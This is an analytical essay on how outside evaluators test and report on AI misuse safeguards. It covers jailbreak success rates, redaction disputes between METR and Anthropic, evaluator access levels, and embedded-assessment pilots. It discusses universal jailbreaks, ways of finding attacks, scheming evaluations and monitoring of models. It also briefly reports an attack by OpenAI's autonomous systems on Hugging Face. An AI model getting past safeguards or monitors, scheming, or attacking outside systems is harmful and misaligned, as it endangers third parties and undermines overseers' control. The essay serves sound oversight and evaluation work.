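In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published test results for five large language models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It found that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks and some gave harmful answers even when testers made no special attempt to get around their safeguards.

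Customers comparing commercial models could not use this result, and other laboratories could not check it, because outsiders did not know which product was Green. The code names also protected the developer of the weakest model from public criticism, which removed a reason to improve it.

These drawbacks were fairly minor in 2024, because the main finding applied to all five models. They would be much more serious for a result like FAR.AI's, in which the systems differed widely. With code names, readers would have learned that two of the four newest systems were easy to break, but not whether the system they used was one of them.

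The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled results from different companies to describe trends across the field. It compares jailbreaking times for an older and a newer system without naming either, so a reader cannot tell whether one developer improved or whether the newer system came from a developer that was already better at safeguards.

There are two reasonable arguments for code names. An institute that relies on voluntary access may lose it if it embarrasses the companies that cooperate, and early private warnings to developers might prevent more harm than a public ranking. The institute does name models in some of its work, such as the 2026 evaluations of the hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview that Timm and colleagues cite. But developers' consent to those reports does not imply that they would accept a published list of failed safeguards,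 which, unlike a high capability score, cannot be good publicity.

The other argument against naming models is that attackers will learn which ones to target. FAR.AI warns that malicious users could look for the model most willing to help. But attackers can often find a very weak system themselves. Since 63 of 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, someone with FAR.AI's tools would have a 93% chance of finding at least one in 40 random tries (1 − 0.937⁴⁰, a calculation not in the FAR.AI report). Naming Grok therefore gave customers a great deal of information while giving such an attacker little that a short search would not have revealed.

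The argument is stronger for a system with a single weakness that took experts weeks to find. Even then, the evaluator can name the system and keep the technique secret. The evaluator could also publish early under a code name and add the real name when the disclosure deadline passes. Gray Swan already does something similar in its contests, where the models' names appear only in the results.

### Redaction by the company under evaluation

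The most prominent recent dispute over redaction concerns AI research, not misuse safeguards, but it raises the same problem for readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

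METR could publish its broadest conclusions, such as its finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Readers can still examine the argument from benchmark scores. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of those scores gave a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and that other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The benchmarks alone are therefore compatible with almost no speed-up. METR's final estimate of about two times also relied on evidence that readers cannot see.

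The redactions also make it harder for readers to judge whether AI R&D will keep accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. Outside experts would have been especially useful in interpreting it.

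Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, repeated this reason, called the information highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). The argument is partly about safety, because details that help rivals build stronger models sooner could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons.

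METR did not endorse this reasoning, and according to Brinsa it regretted that readers had to rely so heavily on its judgement. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Otherwise, Cotra argues, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that some redaction is necessary, and notes that METR's report on an incident involving Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

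Cotra also argues that competing companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is legally and socially difficult. She sees this as a reason to publish evidence, whereas Anthropic wants to redact information that rivals would learn from. The two positions are compatible if they concern different information. Training methods could help rivals build more capable models, but a description of a good safeguard mainly helps them prevent misuse. The risk of rivals learning something would be a much weaker reason to redact a general account of how a company's safeguards failed.

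Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much an omission can matter near a threshold. Brinsa reports that the public version said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

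In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording matched the central estimate but suggested a clearer margin than the private evidence supported. The same problem could arise in a test of safeguards. If a developer promises to keep the success rate of attacks below 5% and withholds a measured rate of 4.9%, the evaluator should at least say that the result was close to the limit.

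### How METR marked the gaps

METR was open about the redactions. A summary at the top of its assessment explains both sides' rights, Anthropic's stated reason and how much evidence is missing. A table lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and notes in the text mark other gaps. METR says these descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

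METR could do this because it had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, readers may mistake a heavily redacted report for a complete one.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and said it had seen five passages missing from the public version. METR (2026) published its reviews of two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

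A company's power to veto reports can also distort the public record, even if every published report is unredacted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. Suppose, though, that a company commissions ten reviews, four of them critical, and vetoes three of the critical ones. The public would see seven complete and accurate reviews, only one of them critical. Evaluators could announce each review when it begins, so that outsiders notice if it never appears.

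Evidence redacted from the public version of a report can still be shared with some readers in confidence. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for keeping the material out of the public version but arguing that this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

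Byrne's reply is convincing within its limits. White's letter gives a reason to keep the details from rivals, but not from a committee bound to secrecy. Anthropic could answer that committees leak, or that one exception would lead to requests from other parliaments. Those risks are real, but limiting access to a supervised reading room or a single technical adviser would reduce them. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of the assessment, suggests that the US Congress should also ask for the full report and subpoena it if necessary.

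### What a report can nearly always include

Evaluators can usually publish the basic facts about a test without helping attackers or revealing a developer's secrets. The table lists nine such facts, each with an example from a published evaluation. The two examples about Mythos 5.1 come from a September 2026 summary in which METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research.

| What to state | Published example |
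|---|---|
| The claim tested | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which says what attacks a system must resist |
| Access received | METR on Mythos 5.1: API access with visible reasoning, for 10 business days |
| Dates of testing | FAR.AI: the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026 |
| Effort | AI Security Institute: 10 minutes and more than 7 hours of expert time |
| Number of attempts | FAR.AI: 1,500 attacks, each tried first on 8 requests per domain |
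| Threshold for success | FAR.AI: a universal jailbreak works on at least 54 of 72 requests |
| Judge error | FAR.AI: 23.6% of real jailbreaks missed, 2.3% of other answers wrongly flagged |
| What is missing, and who decided | METR on AI research at Anthropic: a table of evidence it could and could not discuss |
| The developer's power over the text | METR on Mythos 5.1: Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |

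When evaluators describe their access, they should also state where their evidence came from. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own. A reader who knew only that METR had tested the model might assume that METR had produced most of the evidence.

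A few details are risky to publish exactly. If an account sent 3,000 harmful requests before the provider banned it, publishing that number would show attackers how long they can safely continue. Exact dates can reveal which company is behind a code name, and a description of access can reveal an unannounced model. The evaluator can instead give a range, such as "more than 1,000 requests" or "in the autumn", and explain why it is not more precise.

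### A model results statement

A short statement can contain all nine items. In this invented example, an evaluator called Larch has tested Alder-3, a model made by the company Alder.

> From 2 to 13 November 2026, Larch tested whether Alder-3, served through its public API, stops novices from getting usable help with chemical weapons. Larch used an ordinary customer account and saw only final answers. Two experts spent 60 hours writing 400 attacks and tried each once on 50 requests. The best attack scored 22%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Among answers checked by hand, the judge missed 15 of 100 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 others. The result does not cover agents, fine-tuning or stolen weights. Larch withheld prompts, attacks and answers. Alder received the draft ten working days before publication and could correct facts and redact trade secrets. It removed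 one passage, but the conclusion does not depend on that passage.

The first sentence identifies which service Larch tested and when, so readers should check for changes before applying the result to a later configuration. It also states the claim narrowly. Larch used experts to test protection against novices. This is a demanding test because most novices probably can't find an attack that experts can't. The result would be weaker evidence of protection against a trained chemist who knows which questions to ask.

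Larch's ordinary account made it harder for Alder to single out the evaluator for different treatment. Since Larch saw only final answers, the statement does not identify which layer stopped the attacks.

Readers can judge from the 60 hours how hard Larch looked for universal jailbreaks, and so how much weight to give its failure to find any. The number of attempts is also useful, because two teams can spend the same time on very different numbers of attacks. Larch tried each attack once per request, so an attacker who repeats a failed request might do better. The experts also chose their attacks instead of drawing them at random, so readers cannot use the statement to estimate what share of all possible attacks would work.

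The best attack's score, 22%, is the most informative number. If Larch had reported only that no attack reached 75%, readers couldn't have ruled out a best score of 74%. With the exact score, they can also check whether the judge's errors might have hidden a universal jailbreak. An attack that really worked on 75% of requests would score about 64% with this judge (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.02), assuming the error rates are the same for every attack. That is far above 22%, so the errors are unlikely to have hidden a universal jailbreak among the attacks Larch tried. But the best attack still got harmful answers to 11 of 50 requests, so it would be misleading to describe this result as "no jailbreaks found".

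Larch reports the judge's errors as counts because percentages would hide how small the sample was. With only 100 harmful answers, the judge's true miss rate could easily be 10% or 20%.

The sentence about agents, fine-tuning and stolen weights lists three ways to misuse the model that Larch did not test. Without it, a customer who lets Alder-3 run software on its own might think the result applies to that use.

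The last two sentences separate Larch's decisions from Alder's. Larch withheld its prompts, the attacks and the harmful answers, and a vetted reader could ask Larch for them. Alder removed one passage under a right that covers only trade secrets. Readers have to trust Larch's claim that the conclusion does not depend on that passage, but they know the passage exists and whom to ask about it. If the conclusion does depend on the passage, Larch should say so and describe the missing evidence as fully as Alder allows.

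## What would deeper access change, and who sets its terms?

Larch, the hypothetical evaluator, could report that its best attack got harmful answers to 11 of 50 requests. It could not tell whether Alder's filters or the model's own refusals had stopped the other 39, and more attacks through the public API would not have shown which. To find out, Larch would have needed something only Alder could provide, such as a way to switch the filters off.

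### The case against relying on black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the general case for deeper access. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs tries a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and good behaviour on those is weak evidence about the rest. The auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately. Results can mislead because they depend heavily on which prompts the auditor chooses, and a model's explanations of its own behaviour are an unreliable guide to what caused it. Such audits are also less useful to developers, since a list of failures seldom points to a cause they can fix.

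With white-box access, an auditor can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would raise or lower the chance of a particular answer. The auditor can then use the gradients to search for jailbreaks instead of guessing. The auditor can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a text, or fine-tune the model to see whether refusal training removed dangerous knowledge or only hid it. Casper and colleagues also ask for what they call "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

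Most people who misuse a hosted model never see its gradients, so an attack that needs gradients may work only for the auditor. An auditor's failure to find an attack is more informative. If an auditor with the weights and several weeks cannot get the model to answer a harmful request, a customer with a chat window probably can't either. Che and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea on open-weight models and found that attacks on a model's internals gave a cautious estimate of how well unfamiliar text-only attacks would do. Their experiments did not cover the filters that a hosted service adds outside the model.

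### Three levels of access

Charnock, Casper and colleagues propose terms for describing what an evaluator receives. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, then combine the first two into three access levels. They wrote these terms for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the table's last column, on safeguards, is this report's inference.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | What it could add to a test of safeguards |
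|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Minor updates, models that pose low risk | Attacks before release, possibly with some layers switched off |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | Large jumps in capability | Filter scores, word probabilities, a description of each layer |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Gradient-guided attacks, fine-tuning as a thief would do it, filter logs |

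Some evaluators get no access before release, while others get more than 20 business days. With longer access they can design tests for the particular system, fix their mistakes and run the tests again. But longer testing takes up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

In this scheme, an evaluator who queries a version without refusals, or with the classifiers disabled, still has only black-box access, because they see only outputs. Yet this may be the most useful thing a developer can offer someone testing safeguards. Suppose Alder lets Larch repeat its best attack with the filters off, and the model now gives harmful answers to 35 of the 50 requests. The filters had been stopping 24 requests and the model had refused only 15, so Alder depends mostly on its filters. If a version with no refusal training then answers 48 of the 50 plain requests usefully, Larch also knows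 that someone who stole the weights could get useful answers to nearly all of them.

Testing layers separately can also require far fewer attempts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 attack in 10,000 gets through a whole system, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts with no successes, by the rule of three. If the system has two layers that fail independently, 300 attempts against each with no successes would support roughly the same conclusion, because each layer would then miss fewer than 1 attack in 100. These calculations are not from Charnock and colleagues. Layers often fail on the same requests, though, so the tester would have to collect attacks that one layer misses and try them on the other before relying on this shortcut.

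Grey-box access shows how close the system came to failing. If 20 of the 24 requests that Alder's filters stopped had scored between 0.51 and 0.55, against a threshold of 0.50, slight rewording would probably get many of them through. Without the scores, Larch could not tell this case from one in which all 24 requests scored 0.99. Word probabilities can also reveal rare failures. If a model starts to comply once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who sees only answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A tester who can read the probability of the first few words may notice the problem after one attempt.

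A filter's logs can show whether it ran for every customer on every day, how often it blocked legitimate users, and how long flagged accounts stayed open. Evaluators cannot learn these things by sending requests, however many they send. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on the last figure. Reading logs does not require access to the weights, so a developer could combine comprehensive information with black-box access to several versions of the system. That combination fits none of the three levels neatly, but it may be the best option available for evaluating misuse safeguards, because the developer can keep the weights, its most valuable secret, private.

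The levels also have a legal purpose. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promises external evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret these phrases as AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, though they expect the standards to change. If AL1, which is black-box access with minimal information, counts as "best practice", a developer could cite the paper to justify giving evaluators little more than customers get. This would be a weak defence for a new flagship model, because the paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models.

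### What a developer risks by opening up

An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and query its classifiers learns what harm the model could help with, where the classifiers are weak and how to get past them. Attackers could use all of this if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues also consider a malicious evaluator who uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Lesser access is risky too, because researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from the word probabilities it returned. Evaluators who work with several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

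Attackers also target evaluators directly. In its *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. The stolen key worked only for public models, but a key to a version without refusals would have given the thieves access to outputs that the safeguards are meant to block.

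*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) offers a way to match protections to such risks. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops with evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier labs. The paper lists seven kinds of risk: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. Its access–risk matrix rates the severity of each risk under six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure.

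To use the matrix, a developer finds the type of access an evaluation needs, identifies the serious risks and chooses controls for them. Each control is technical, procedural or contractual, and the framework assigns it to the developer, the evaluator or both. METR's stolen key, for example, would be a credential compromise at the query level, and a key that expires at the end of each test would limit the damage. The ratings are expert judgments, not measured frequencies. Google, which supported the project, has an interest in how much access evaluators can demand, although evaluators also took part.

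Hurel and colleagues want the field to agree on its terminology. They count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues treat such information separately. Without a shared definition, an evaluator whose contract promised "white-box access" might expect documents that the developer never meant to share.

Many of the protections that Charnock and colleagues propose come from other industries:

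- Restricted interfaces, through which evaluators analyse a model's internals without holding the weights
- Secure rooms for reading documents on site, with escorts and screening of staff
- Temporary accounts that switch themselves off, with access only to what each person's task requires
- Logs of which files each evaluator opened and what they did
- Confidentiality agreements and rules of engagement

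Setting all this up takes time from staff who may never have done it. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms instead of negotiating every contract. They conclude that companies can probably manage the risks. That seems reasonable for documents and queries but less certain for a model version without refusals, because someone who learns how to get past a filter in a secure room will still know how after leaving.

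The protections can also reveal the evaluator's methods to the developer. If the developer logs every query and file, it learns which weaknesses the evaluator is looking for and can fix them before the test ends. Secure enclaves, the hardware behind attestation, could keep each side's secrets from the other, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient and easier to run before anyone can rely on them at scale.

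### The pledges of September 2026

Four developers went beyond ordinary testing for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, giving METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

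In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). These outsiders would work inside the company, check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever its rivals did.

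OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix the problems assessors find before publication, Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

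Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. METR publishes the results, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. These terms improve on the earlier ones for Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw only Anthropic's internal risk report and whose review the company could have vetoed. But Anthropic kept a right to redact sensitive information, and used that right heavily in METR's November assessment.

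### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the partners' announcements and on the passages of OpenAI's text quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Partner | What it will examine | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
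| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the monitors that watch models for misbehaviour.

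Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of its contract in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get access from early December to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

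Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about the internal-only models. If Transluce found that one of those models deceived its testers, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see the finding in the unredacted report. The public would learn nothing about it unless the problem also appeared in a released model. This rule protects unannounced products, but it also keeps the public from learning about systems that outsiders have no other way to examine.

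Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Its terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what staff say in conversation, such as that a monitor was off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the deal.

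The rule on conversations is defensible, because employees misremember things and a published rumour could harm the company and the evaluator. But it makes evidence from staff much less useful when the company would prefer not to confirm it, which is when an outsider most needs that evidence.

### Misuse, or loss of control?

OpenAI's arrangements with its four partners mainly address loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. None of the partners has the task of finding out whether a customer can get help with a weapon. OpenAI's announcement mentions "safeguards", but the passage Mowshowitz quotes refers to controls on the model itself during training and internal use.

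Anthropic's programme is broader but has the same emphasis. METR's first large assessment under it concerned the speed of AI research. In its October announcement, Anthropic also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. It said it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. SecureBio's work is the most likely to bear on misuse.

There is good reason for this emphasis, since anyone with an account can attack a misuse filter, but outsiders have no access to a training run or an internal model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Customer misuse begins only when customers get the system, so such tests catch far more of it.

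Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm. This applies equally to misuse. Someone testing Claude through Anthropic's own service cannot tell whether the same filters run when Amazon or Google hosts it. An embedded evaluator could check the configuration and logs, then switch off one layer of safeguards at a time, as Larch wanted to do. The contracts for loss-of-control work could serve as templates for such an assessment, although the evaluator would need stricter rules for handling dangerous answers.

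Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state specific safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify each one. This design would transfer well to safeguard evaluations. For misuse, a claim might be that no novice can get usable help with a chemical weapon in less than 50 hours of trying. This resembles the AI Security Institute's advice to start from a statement of what the safeguards must prevent.

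### Do the terms match the promises?

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, set a standard for such agreements two months before OpenAI announced its own. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table compares the letter's five conditions with the published terms of OpenAI's pilots. The forum did not make this comparison.

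| Minimum condition | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Transluce controls its text and takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Four organisations, all working on alignment, monitoring or model internals |
| Public findings, with redaction only for a few critical interests | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
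| Protection from retaliation | Transluce's public list of terms mentions none |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access is not comparable |

Several of the letter's signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from such access, but its conditions are reasonable. Anthropic does not clearly meet all of them either. Its right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment was wider than the letter allows. The letter also rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the company, and Accenture announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

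The sharpest criticism of OpenAI concerns Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

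Mowshowitz welcomes the partners and the work but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord on AI, without mentioning what Altman had promised. By 4 December, Apollo itself was complaining about limited access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". A pilot can reasonably start small, but this one does not provide employee-like access, as Transluce itself says. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

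Gyges doubts that even generous access would make METR a real check on Anthropic, on the grounds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. The point about authority is the strongest, because hiring more people or moving offices would not fix it. METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, which does Anthropic some harm, but it cannot stop a release.

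Access alone does not produce evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" loss-of-control risk is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies rarely make claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Testers already know how to measure misuse safeguards, by contrast, using attack success rates, expert hours and comparisons with and without the safeguards, so deeper access would improve those measurements.

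### What the law requires

Developers still set most of the terms of access. The EU's code comes closest to a general duty to give evaluators access, but companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The code calls for "appropriate" access, which leaves much of the detail to negotiation.

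A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company covered by the law could not simply stop the outside audits, as it could with a voluntary pilot.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.
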